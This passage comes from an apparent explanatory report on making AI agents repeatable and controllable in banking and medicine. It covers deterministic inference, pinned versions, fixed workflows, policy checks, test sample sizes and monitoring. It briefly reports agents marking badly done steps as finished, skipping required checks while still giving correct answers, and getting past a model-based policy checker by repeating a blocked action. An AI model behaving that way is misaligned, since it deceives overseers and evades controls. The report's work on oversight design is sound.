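Detent, from November 2026, has the smallest reported slowdown, taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary modes. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast calculation routines already give the same result at any batch size, and that outputs change because the server switches between routines. Detent fixes the few values that determine the choice of routine, six for one of their main models and nine for the other. An engineer has to tune these values for the expected traffic, and in one test Detent took about four times as long with values tuned for different traffic as with the right ones.

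Speed is therefore no longer a strong objection for a bank that runs its own model, provided Detent's results hold up outside the laboratory. The standard software is less advanced. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. In 2025 LMSYS recommended SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, but SGLang's newer documentation page *Deterministic Inference* also lists production use.

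All these methods work only within one setup. Zhao and colleagues do not promise identical output if the type or number of chips running the model, the software version or the number format changes. A bank that upgrades its servers should expect some outputs to change and should retest the agent. If its backup data center has different chips, switching to it during an outage could change the decision on a borderline alert.

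### Versions, data and timing

Identical arithmetic doesn't help if the provider has updated the model or the model receives different text. Pinning the model version, either by requesting a specific one or by keeping a copy, addresses updates. Khatchadourian lists other things to hold fixed, including the prompt, the tool definitions, the rule for when the agent stops, and the parser, the software that turns the model's text into an action or a decision. The model's input also includes documents and memories that the agent retrieves, and these can differ even when the question is the same.

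Pinning delays improvements as well as unwanted changes. If a new version fixes a dangerous error in drug doses, a hospital that has pinned the old one keeps the error until it has tested the replacement.

Data behind the tools changes too. For testing, an organization can use a snapshot, such as a copy of the sanctions list from June 1. If the agent can change data during a test, the tester must restore the snapshot before the next run. A live agent needs more current data, so the bank can give each day's list a version number and use the same version for every alert that day. Two identical alerts that day then at least get the same facts. However, payments to a firm added to the list that morning might go through until the next day. That delay may be unacceptable for sanctions but harmless for a table of industry codes.

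When an agent makes several calls at once, the timing of the results can change the model's input. Suppose the agent requests the importer's profile and a risk score together, and the software adds each result to the model's text as it arrives. The order then depends on which database responds first. The software can instead wait for all the results and add them in a fixed order, but it must then always wait for the slowest. Timeouts are harder to eliminate. If a database fails to respond, the agent may retry or continue without the result, and no model setting can prevent that. Stopping and passing the case to a person would at least make the agent's response to a timeout predictable.

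Storing answers for reuse suits standard questions, such as a drug's maximum daily dose, better than payment alerts, which rarely repeat exactly. Stored answers can also go out of date. A stored decision to dismiss an alert becomes dangerous once the payee is added to the sanctions list, so the software should reuse an answer only if the underlying data hasn't changed.

### What customers of hosted models can control

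An organization that rents a model over the internet controls its own prompts, tools and data, but the provider controls the servers.

| Source of variation | Remedy | Main cost | Can a customer of a hosted model apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Likeliest token, or a fixed seed | Sometimes worse results, or dependence on the seed | Only where the provider offers the setting |
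| Server load | Calculation independent of batch size | From 1.04 to about 10 times the time per token | No, the provider would have to do it |
| Model updates | Pinned version | Delayed improvements | Partly, until the provider withdraws the version |
| Prompts and tool definitions | Pinned versions | Retesting after each change | Yes |
| Tool data | Snapshots | Out-of-date information | Yes, for data it can copy |
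| Timing of calls | Fixed order of results | Waiting for the slowest call | Yes, except for failures |
| Any of these, when an identical input returns | Stored answers | Old or wrong answers persist | Yes |

Setting a seed may not make a hosted model's output repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers accept a seed but may promise only their best effort to repeat results, because they can change the machines and software behind the service. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 through the hosted service of its developer, Mistral, the share of problems it solved varied from one set of runs to the next, even at temperature zero.

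Providers have had little reason to offer more, because one customer's deterministic request could slow down everyone else's. Methods such as LLM-42 limit most of the overhead to the requests that need repeatability, so a provider could now sell it as an option.

Until then, an organization that wants identical text every time generally has to run the model itself or have a contractor run it on dedicated machines. This limits the organization to models whose developers have released the weights, the numbers learned in training. vLLM's developers have tested its deterministic mode on many of these models, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

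### Reworded questions

The main objection to this approach, which also applies to fixed software, is that a trivial change to the input, such as a reworded question, can still change the answer. Bjarnason and colleagues cite studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation, capital letters or the order of examples substantially affected models' performance. An agent might always dismiss the importer's payment when the note reads "deposit, spring order" but always escalate it when the note reads "spring order deposit". Real cases almost never arrive in identical words, so exact repeatability would rarely protect one customer from being treated differently from another.

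The objection is strongest for close calls. If a model scores "dismiss" and "escalate" almost equally, fixing the temperature and the arithmetic doesn't make the evidence clearer. The decision then depends on the note's wording instead of chance.

Supporters can reply that repeatability makes such faults much easier to find. Suppose an agent whose answers vary between runs dismisses an alert on 90% of runs with one wording and on 80% with another. A tester would need about 200 runs of each wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a repeatable agent, one run of each wording shows whether the answers differ.

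Repeatability also helps trace a fault to its cause. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs as controls, to show whether a change in behavior came from the prompt, the tool definitions, the parser or the model version. If a hospital changes one sentence of a repeatable agent's prompt, holds everything else fixed and sees different answers on 6 of 500 test cases, the new sentence caused all six changes. With a variable agent, some of those answers might have changed anyway.

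An organization that tests an agent at temperature zero and then deploys it at a higher temperature hasn't tested the system it is using. DeepSWE-preview's results differed by 11 percentage points between the two settings. Hydari and Iqbal don't conclude, however, that agents should always run at temperature zero in deployment.

Comparing two wordings of a case can show that the agent's answer changed, but not whether the agent generally treats people worse if they write in short sentences or make spelling mistakes. To learn that, a tester needs to try many wordings of many cases, even if the agent is repeatable.

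Finding a fault doesn't repair it either, and no tester can try every wording. Ordinary software can remove some differences before the input reaches the model, for example by converting 0.5 g to 500 mg, shortening "Limited" to "Ltd" and putting the fields of an alert in a fixed order. It can't do this reliably for free text such as the importer's note, because it would have to recognize when two differently worded notes mean the same thing.

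## The case for fixed logic on critical steps and agent freedom elsewhere

A bank can let an agent search, read and propose, and let programmed rules make the decision or authorize the action. The agent can then read an importer's note, which a rule engine can't do, but the bank doesn't rely on it to run the sanctions check. Supporters of this compromise accept that the agent's searches and wording will vary from run to run, but they want the critical steps to work the same way every time, in a form that an auditor can read.

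In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) write that a rule engine suits insurance decisions when the logic is known and the relevant facts are available, while a language model is useful when those facts are in a description of the business or an underwriter's notes. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* makes the stronger claim that, in medicine, running a written decision procedure as code is cheaper and more reliable than asking a model to work it out again for each patient, provided people can name and check the factors it depends on.

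### Four designs

In a fixed workflow, a program runs the same stages in a set order and calls a language model inside some of them. For the importer's alert, the program would fetch the customer's profile, screen the payee against the sanctions list and request a risk score. It would then ask the model whether the note about a spring order fits the importer's history. The model couldn't skip the sanctions check because the program would always run it. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) applies this idea to customs codes and uses the term "deterministic agentic workflow". The term is a little too strong, since the order of the stages is fixed but the model's answer within a stage can still vary.

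A workflow can also branch. In one design from *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, a control program reads the result of each tool call, works out the next step from the written procedure, and gives the model only the instructions and tools for that step. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested a looser version, where a server releases one instruction at a time and the agent must report finishing it before receiving the next. The agent no longer plans its own path, but it could still do a step badly and report it as finished.

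Another design has the model collect facts for a rule engine. MedDEx, the system in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, handles a patient's record in four steps:

1. A language model reads the record and fills in a form. The form lists the conditions that the guideline depends on and the values allowed for each.
2. Ordinary code calculates whatever follows from those facts, such as the stage of a cancer.
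3. The code follows the guideline's decision tree to the treatments it permits.
4. The language model writes a treatment plan from the permitted options.

The program determines every step, although the model has some choice at the end if the guideline permits several treatments. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a similar prototype for commercial insurance with ten underwriting rules. A "hard stop" rule sends the application to a person regardless of the system's confidence score. A "warning" rule only lowers that score and adds a note to the audit trail.

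An agent has more freedom if it plans its own investigation and fixed logic controls only certain actions. Suppose the agent proposes to dismiss the importer's alert. A policy check searches the record for the payee's sanctions result. If there is none, the check blocks the dismissal and reports the missing result to the agent. If the result is there and the payment exceeds $25,000, as this one does, the check escalates the case to an investigator. Otherwise it allows the dismissal. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye et al., 2026) describes a similar separation of proposals from authorization in QuantHarness, a system for developing trading strategies.

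A check on the final action can miss what the agent failed to do earlier. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated sectors, describes two agents that both correctly file a customer's dispute over an unauthorized transaction. One leaves out a required step, but the bank's database looks the same afterwards. The policy check therefore has to verify each required step.

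Some policy checkers are themselves language models. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) presents a prototype for Erste Bank in which a model extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks corporate loan files against them for exceptions, missing information and possible violations. Such a checker may catch problems that nobody has managed to express in code, but it isn't fixed logic and could give different verdicts on the same file.

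Finally, a system can let the agent work freely but require it to call a validated calculator whenever it needs a number. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a system with 55 clinical calculators. The model identifies the calculation and extracts the inputs from a patient's notes, and the calculator does the arithmetic. Choosing the right calculator can be difficult. In *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), some requests state only a clinical goal, some require several calculators, and some require one calculator's result as an input to another. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) therefore scores separately whether a model fetched the necessary data, chose the right calculator and got the right number.

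The calculators need testing too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 errors in the calculators supplied with a well-known research benchmark, including wrong coefficients in a kidney-function formula and typing errors that silently set parts of a score to zero. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a language model writes each calculator in advance, and the researchers test each one on eight examples. Eight examples could easily miss an error at a boundary, so a hospital would also want to compare the code with the published formula.

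| Design | What chooses the next step? | What does fixed logic control? | What can still vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow with model calls | The program | The order of stages and the required lookups | The model's answers within a stage |
| Fact extraction for a rule engine | The program | The decision, once it has the facts | The facts |
| Proposal and policy check | The agent, until it proposes a restricted action | Whether the action goes ahead | The path, the evidence and the proposal |
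| Required calculators | The agent | The arithmetic | The choice of calculator and its inputs |

A single system can use fixed logic for one step and a model for the others. *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (2025) sketches such a system for hospital triage. In its design, a model interprets the record, a decision tree assigns the risk category, and the model then suggests next steps and can call calculators.

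### Which steps to fix

For each step, designers can ask how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether anyone would notice in time. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, similarly advises banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking* describes banks that build an agent first and try to add controls later, when the pressure to expand its use is greatest. Deloitte recommends settling the agent's permitted actions, required evidence and conditions for escalation before building it.

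For the importer's alert, the three questions have different answers at different steps. If the agent runs a poor search for news about the payee, it can search again, so the bank can leave that step free. If it skips the sanctions check, the bank may send money it can't recover to someone it must not pay, possibly without anyone finding out, so that step should be fixed. When the agent escalates an alert, an investigator will review the case and can correct a mistake, though this takes time, but probably nobody will look again at an alert it dismisses. The bank could reasonably let the agent escalate freely but require every dismissal to pass a policy check.

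Drug makers have an established method for this kind of judgment, called failure mode and effects analysis. Staff score each possible failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores. In an invented example, a skipped sanctions check might score 9 × 3 × 9 = 243, and a badly worded summary 3 × 6 × 2 = 36. A known weakness of the method is that a disastrous but rare failure that is fairly easy to detect might score only 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, less than the bad summary. A designer should therefore also use fixed logic for any step whose failure would be intolerable, whatever its total score.

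Some critical steps can't use fixed logic because nobody can write an adequate rule for them. For example, whether "deposit, spring order" is a believable explanation for a $48,000 payment depends on the importer's trade, its history and the time of year. The bank then has to accept a step whose result can vary or have a person decide, which helps only if the person reviews the case properly.

*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a way to use experience to choose which steps should follow fixed logic. Agents first handle the work freely. When a pattern recurs and passes tests, the system turns it into a fixed workflow that no longer calls a language model. New kinds of cases still go to the agents. Over eight months at the organization that tried this, costs fell by more than 70% while the volume of work doubled, but there was no controlled comparison and the work was not in finance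 or medicine. The method also selects common steps, which are not necessarily critical. Because the system builds its tests from the agents' own past runs, it could make a frequent mistake permanent without careful human review.

### The right rule with the wrong facts

Suppose the importer's owner earns $4,000 a month. An agent reads the application and finds debt payments of $1,600 a month, including those on the new loan. The bank's rule allows debt payments of up to 43% of income. The owner's are 1,600 / 4,000 = 40%, so the rule approves the loan.

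But the agent missed a $200 car payment that appears only on the ninth page of a bank statement. The true ratio is 1,800 / 4,000 = 45%, and the bank should not have approved the loan. The rule was correct and the code ran properly, so an auditor who reruns the rule on the stored facts will get the same wrong result every time, a 40% ratio and an approval.

The opposite error would harm the owner. If the true payments were $1,600 but the agent counted a $200 payment twice, the rule would refuse the loan, and the bank would send a notice citing excessive debt. The notice would accurately reflect the bank's calculation even though the total was wrong.

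A validated medical formula can fail in the same way. Suppose the patient with high blood pressure is a 70-year-old man whose latest blood test shows 2.4 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The agent uses a value of 1.2 from a test last spring, so the standard formula, CKD-EPI, estimates his kidney function at about 65 instead of about 28. Many drugs are unsafe or need a lower dose when this figure is below 30. The agent chose the right calculator and the calculator worked correctly, but the patient could still receive a dangerous dose.

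In both examples, the free steps determined what evidence reached the fixed step. The decision may not even be repeatable, because the agent could find the car payment on one run and miss it on the next. The more facts a rule needs, the greater the risk that the decision will change between runs, just as a path with more steps is less likely to repeat.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* measured how much a rule engine depends on its inputs. With MedDEx's full preparation of the facts, the engine chose the same treatment scenario as the clinicians for 67.0% of lung cancer patients. The researchers then kept the rules the same and removed parts of the preparation. Agreement fell to 65.3% without the code that calculates the cancer's stage, and to 54.5% when they also removed a separate request to the model for facts about staging. When the engine received only a free-text description of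 the patient and the model's guess at the stage, agreement was 24.7%.

### Protecting the facts

The simplest protection is a link from each fact to its source. *LabFactory*'s model must supply evidence from the patient's notes for every value it extracts, and the calculator returns the values it used and its working. If the link includes the date of the blood test, a doctor can see that the creatinine result is months old. Links don't help with the missed car payment, because the agent can't link to a fact it didn't find.

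Required lookups help more with omissions. The bank's program could fetch the owner's credit report for every application, whether or not the agent requested it. The hospital's program could take the latest creatinine result directly from the laboratory database, so the model couldn't select an old one. Bypassing the model is generally safer when a fact already exists in a reliable database. The insurance prototype in *Governing the Edge* doesn't do this yet. Its hard-stop rules use facts taken from the application documents, such as a driver's traffic violations, so a reading error could prevent a rule from stopping the case.

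Cross-checks compare facts that should agree. If the credit report lists payments of $1,800 and the agent reports $1,600, the program can stop until the difference is explained. It can also test whether a value is possible. *LabFactory*'s checks on units and plausibility send suspicious inputs back to the model for another attempt. A plausibility check would miss the old creatinine value because 1.2 is an ordinary result, but a rule that rejects blood tests more than a week old would catch it.

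The system also needs to stop when data are missing. A blank in the owner's list of debts might mean that the owner has no other debts or that the agent never checked, and a program that treats both as zero will approve too many loans. The form should therefore have separate values for "none found" and "not checked", and the rule should not run when the value is "not checked". A tool that returns nothing creates the same ambiguity. Schabert and Peters mention that, in their step instructions, they told agents to treat an empty result as success. That may be harmless with simulated tools, but not with a sanctions service that has failed to respond.

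### Comparisons on the same tasks

Schabert and Peters ran the broadest comparison, with 15,475 trials across 13 kinds of work, including patient intake and checks on business customers. They gave four models the same written procedures, either all at once or one step at a time, and counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. Depending on the model, 76% to 95% of runs met that standard when the agent received the whole procedure at once, and 95% to 99% did when it received one step at a time.

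Requiring only half of the expected tools is a low standard for a bank that must perform every check. When the researchers required all of them, step-by-step delivery made two of the more capable models slightly worse, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. They warn that this stricter measure is unreliable because the benchmark doesn't specify exactly which tools each case needs.

The results on checking business customers are the most relevant to banks. When the model Kimi K2.5 was given the whole procedure at once, it answered 71 of 90 cases correctly, but in 34 of those 71 it had run fewer than half of the required checks. When it was given one step at a time, it answered only 54 correctly, but it ran the required checks in all 54. The other three models also got fewer of these cases right when given one step at a time. A bank that looked only at accuracy would have preferred the agent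 that was given the whole procedure, although nearly half of that agent's correct answers rested on too few checks to satisfy an examiner.

Overall, step-by-step delivery reduced the accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, mainly because the model reprocessed the growing conversation at each step. For Kimi K2.5, the cost rose from 2.1 to 4.4 cents per case, which hardly matters if the model replaces an hour of an investigator's time.

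*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* compared a rule engine with a language model at choosing among nine treatment scenarios for lung cancer patients. Both received the same facts, including the correct stage. The rule engine agreed with the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, and the best version of the model agreed in 59.5%. Telling the model to reason step by step didn't help. On another set of questions, MedDEx was about as accurate as a system in which several model "specialists" discuss each case, but it used 2 model calls per case instead of about 21 and took 1.1 seconds instead of 152.

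These experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a leading model of late 2026 would probably come closer to the rules. Reading the records was also harder than applying the rules. MedDEx worked out the exact stage of the cancer for only 18% to 32% of patients, depending on the model and language.

Some benchmarks are also built in a way that favors fixed rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), written by the maker of a commercial eligibility engine, reports that the engine matched every test answer and acknowledges that this follows from running the written specification. If the correct answers come from the same rules as the engine, a perfect score shows that the code works but is little evidence that the rules suit real applicants.

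Richardson and colleagues tested a mixed design for insurance on 635 invented applications from small businesses. A single call to GPT-5.2 correctly chose whether to accept, reject or refer an application 77.6% of the time. A structured pipeline, which made the model check for missing facts, look them up and review its use of the underwriting rules, reached 86.5%. The pipeline took 4.7 seconds per application, compared with 1.6 for the single call.

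The pipeline's largest advantage was on the 127 applications that should have been referred to a person because a decisive fact was unavailable anywhere. The single call got 55 of these wrong and the pipeline 20. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the pipeline could consult outside data, though in these cases the outside data didn't contain the answer. The pipeline was slightly worse than the single call on simple violations (81.9% against 84.3%). The language model in the pipeline still applied the rules, so the comparison tests a structured workflow but not a rule engine.

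The effect of a policy check is clearest in a study from outside finance and medicine. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a GPT 5.4 agent on 50 requests from simulated airline customers, running each request four times. Company policy forbade the requested change in 24 cases and permitted a change in the other 26.

| Design | Handled forbidden requests correctly | Completed permitted requests |
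|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Coded check on each action | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| Language model checks each action | 100% | 44.2% |
| Language model guides the whole procedure | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The coded check prevented most of the violations but halved the number of permitted changes that went through. It also made the agent's behavior more uniform, mainly because the agent failed more consistently on permitted requests that it would otherwise have completed only some of the time. The agent completed 19% of the permitted requests on all four attempts, with or without the check.

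Guiding the agent through the whole procedure worked better in both respects. Before the agent replies to the customer, a second model compares the conversation with a map of the policy and sends the agent the requirement it has not yet met. However, this second model is a language model rather than fixed logic, and the agent can get past it by repeating a blocked action.

Adding an agent to rules that already work well can also raise costs. *Priced, not passed* (2026) compared the financial costs of different systems for auditing accounts. It priced a missed error at the possible fine multiplied by the chance of a tax audit, and a false alarm at the cost of an accountant's time. Adding an agent to a strong set of rules made the system more expensive under most of the conditions tested, because the agent raised too many false alarms. The cheapest system used a vision model only to transcribe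 scanned pages and left the rest to the rules.

### Systems in use

Mixed designs were already common a year ago. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in detail and found that 16 used predefined workflows. One of these systems always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but lets the agent decide how to do each step. Only one of the 20 let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment. Developers said they limited their agents' autonomy to keep the systems reliable and let experts oversee them.

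Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) deployed a system at an unnamed, regulated US financial institution to verify the identity of people applying for credit, and they describe it in unusual detail in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. A coordinating program runs four specialized agents in a fixed order. They check the identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, determine which bank-transfer policy applies, and decide whether the applicant needs further verification. The system then recommends passing, referring or rejecting the applicant, and records the reasons.

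The institution previously handled about 100 cases a day with a mixture of rules and staff, and the typical case took two to three days. The new system resolves about four in five cases the same day. The rest go to staff and take up to a week, so some applicants with difficult cases may wait longer than before. About one in nine applicants can't use the system because it requires both a mobile number and an email address.

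The system's most serious failure came from an out-of-date rule. The compliance team had dropped an extra verification step for applicants with high credit scores, but the new policy was still awaiting human approval, so the system kept requiring the step. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to staff whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval.

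Their account usefully includes failures, but it gives no error rate for the system's decisions, and outsiders can't check it because the institution's records are confidential. Other banks' accounts deserve similar caution. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to treat claims of AI adoption with some skepticism because there is no clear definition of an agentic bank or reliable way to measure the return.

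### Unusual cases

Some in the industry, including Patil, Bid and Basu (2026) in *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, expect banks to replace fixed sequences of identity checks with agents that coordinate the work. The main argument against a fixed path is that it stops an agent from noticing something odd and following it up, which is what makes an agent worth using.

The experiments partly support this objection. In Schabert and Peters' trials, receiving one step at a time made the models much worse at some procedures with many branches. The share of cases they got right while following the procedure fell by 21.6 points for classifying videos and by 14.0 for one version of a task to detect abuse of referral rewards. The agents couldn't look ahead to see where a choice would lead. On procedures that the free agents had often failed to follow, the share rose by 13.3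 points for patient intake and 7.6 for checking business customers. Schabert and Peters suggest having the server choose the next branch from the tools' results, much as the control program in *Beyond IVR* does, but they haven't tested this.

Fixed paths also prevent an agent from working around a mistake in the procedure. In a pilot, the step-by-step agents scored 14 points lower than the free ones on a customer-service task. The written procedure had them decide whether to escalate a case before checking whether someone had already resolved it. The records of each step revealed the fault, and reversing the order reduced the gap to 4 points. If nobody had checked those records, the step-by-step agents would have kept escalating resolved cases.

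Other results count against the objection. Richardson and colleagues' pipeline had its largest advantage on incomplete applications, not routine ones. In Kang and colleagues' telephone-company tasks, where the order of steps matters most, guidance raised the share of permitted requests that the agent completed from 18% to 85%. Structure that shows an agent its remaining steps seems to help with difficult cases, while a check that can only block actions tends to leave them unfinished.

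None of these experiments really tests the importer's note. Their designers knew which complications each case would contain and scored the answers against a prescribed procedure or a prepared key. An agent that found a relevant fact nobody had thought of would have earned no credit for it. The evidence therefore shows mainly how mixed designs handle difficult cases that someone anticipated.

A bank can keep some of the agent's judgment by letting it add steps but not remove them. The program would always run the sanctions check and the other required lookups, and the agent could then search further if something looked odd. The bank could also let the agent's findings make a decision more cautious but never less. If the agent noticed that the payee had changed its bank account the day before, it could escalate an alert that the rules would have dismissed. But when the rules escalated the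 importer's payment, the agent could only attach the note about a spring order and the ten years of furniture imports for the investigator. The importer would still wait for a person to release its deposit.

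## The case for testing and records in place of determinism

A bank could let an agent release the importer's deposit by itself if tests showed that the agent rarely made serious mistakes, and if the bank could find and correct any it did make. People who take this position care about how often the agent errs, how serious the errors are, and whether someone can reconstruct each decision and correct it if it was wrong. They care little about whether the agent follows the same path twice. They would prefer an agent that wrongly dismisses 1 alert in 1,000 at random to a rule that wrongly dismisses 1 in 100 in the same way every time.

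In their view, controls should become stricter as the possible harm grows, whatever the technology. This is also the main principle of *Super Intelligence*, the framework that the OCC published for its examiners in November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI.

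### How much experts disagree

Banks and hospitals already depend on decisions that vary, because people make them. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) reports measurements of this variation at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them, without knowing that the study was about consistency. The researchers divided the difference between each pair of values for the same case by the pair's average, so $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the averages at the two firms were 48% and 60%. Staff with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as the rest.

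Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem* describes a 2015 study in which 48 underwriters at a large insurer priced the same risks. In an interview reposted as *So that's noise and you find variability* (2018), Daniel Kahneman said the cases were routine and involved insuring financial firms against fraud. Prices typically differed by 55%, for example $9,500 a year from one underwriter and $16,700 from another. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* adds that the insurer's claims adjusters differed by 43% on payouts for identical claims. The insurer may be one of the two firms in the 2016 article, so these figures may not be independent confirmation.

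Doctors disagree about diagnoses too. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight expert pathologists separately diagnose 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight gave the same diagnosis for 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital's original one in 14.9% of cases, including 15 in which the panel changed an invasive melanoma to a mole and 7 in which it changed a mole to an invasive melanoma.

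Experts also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, a radiologist graded 1,208 chest X-rays twice and put 69% of them in the same severity class both times. Nearly all the others moved by one class. In *Can we trust naked eye assessments of the capillary refill test*, 15 doctors watched three films twice, without being told that the films were repeated, and estimated how many seconds color took to return to a child's skin after someone pressed it. Depending on the film, 13% to 27% of the doctors gave the same number both times, though exact agreement is a strict standard for an estimate by eye.

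### Whether the comparison is fair

The radiologist's two readings are a closer match for an agent that changes its answer between runs than the underwriters' 55%, which is a difference between people. The distinction may not matter much to a customer, who is assigned an underwriter at random just as they would get a random run of an agent. The human evidence is therefore a good reply to the complaint that variable agents fail to treat like cases alike, because the existing process often fails too, but it doesn't make agents easier to test.

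The best comparison gives people and models the same cases. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians and eleven models to sort 30 invented patients into three categories of heart risk. The study measured their agreement with a panel of cardiologists on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Individual clinicians scored from 0.15 to 0.93, and their pooled score was 0.52. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.69.

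But a model can match the average clinician and still make a kind of mistake that clinicians rarely make. None of the clinicians' 240 ratings was wrong by two categories, which would mean placing a very-high-risk patient in the lowest category or the reverse. Six of the models made such errors, and GPT-5 Nano made them in 12.7% of its classifications. These models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

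The same study also supports fixed logic. When the researchers entered the facts each model had extracted into the standard risk formula, which covers 20 of the patients, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. Where a good formula exists, a hospital has little reason to accept the variation.

Models fare better in the comparison when the work has no formula. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts with about ten years' experience and three leading models judged 4,052 items on checklists for grading financial research reports. The analysts agreed with one another 81.1% of the time and with the models 84.8% of the time.

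Kahneman and colleagues would not accept their own results as a defense of variable agents. The executives they worked with found the inconsistency intolerable, and the article attributes much of the success of simple formulas to their giving the same output every time. Human inconsistency makes the present standard low enough for an agent to meet, but an organization could try to raise it instead. In the melanoma study, one hospital that requires a second person to confirm every melanoma differed from the expert panel in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital also used extra imaging and laboratory tests, so the second reader may not explain the whole difference.

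### How many tests are enough

Suppose the bank tests its agent on 300 alerts that it should escalate, and the agent escalates all of them. By the same calculation as for the cracked tablets, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A 1% rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million such decisions. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs without a failure are too few to show that. If the agent failed once, the bank would need about 473 runs to make the same claim.

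A handy approximation is that n clean tests support a failure rate below 3/n. The bank can use it to match the amount of testing to the consequences, as in this invented example:

| Agent's task | Highest tolerable rate of serious errors | Clean tests needed | Serious errors still possible in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize an alert for an investigator | 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| Dismiss an alert about a small payment | 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
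| Dismiss an alert about a large payment | 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 |

Running the agent 30,000 times would cost only $1,320 at 4.4 cents a case, the higher of the two costs that Schabert and Peters measured for one model. But someone has to establish the right answer for each alert, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes apiece. Testing alone soon becomes impractical for errors that must be extremely rare, so the bank will also need a fixed check or a careful human reviewer.

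The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated runs of the same case are not. A bank that ran the importer's alert 300 times would learn a lot about that alert and almost nothing about others. If a bank runs each case m times, it can estimate the equivalent number of independent tests by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same case, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 100 cases, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent tests.

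Repeated runs can also show whether an agent's errors are concentrated in particular cases. An agent with a 2% error rate might fail every time on 2 cases in 100, or fail on 2% of its runs on every case. In the first situation, the bank can look for what the two cases have in common and send similar ones to staff. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* found similar average scores on three runs of a medical task, although 3.4% to 4.9% of the 408 individual classifications changed between any two runs.

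### Subgroups and severe errors

An overall failure rate can also hide a group that the agent serves badly. If 15 of the 300 test alerts involve customers who write in poor English, finding no failures in those 15 supports only the claim that the group's failure rate is below about 18%. A bank that wants to show a rate below 1% for each of ten groups needs about 300 tests per group with no failures, or 3,000 in all.

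Severe errors need their own limit for the same reason. In the heart-risk study, Llama 3.3 put 58% of patients in the right category and DeepSeek V3 put 52%, so a hospital that chose on accuracy alone would have picked Llama. But Llama was the more dangerous model, because 8.5% of its classifications were wrong by two categories and none of DeepSeek's were.

Using one language model to grade another saves labor but can distort all these rates. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. People should therefore grade at least a sample of the answers to learn how far the judge can be trusted.

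### Monitoring and correction

Once the agent is in use, the bank has to look for errors that would otherwise stay hidden, such as alerts the agent wrongly dismissed. Lending has a similar problem. Kahneman and colleagues note that loan officers almost never learn what became of the applicants they rejected.

The bank can have staff review a random sample. Suppose they check 300 dismissals a month, expect an error rate of 0.5%, and investigate if they find five or more errors. They would have a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 2%, they would have a 72% chance of noticing in the first month and a 92% chance by the end of the second. By then, an agent that dismisses 50,000 alerts a month would have made about 2,000 errors.

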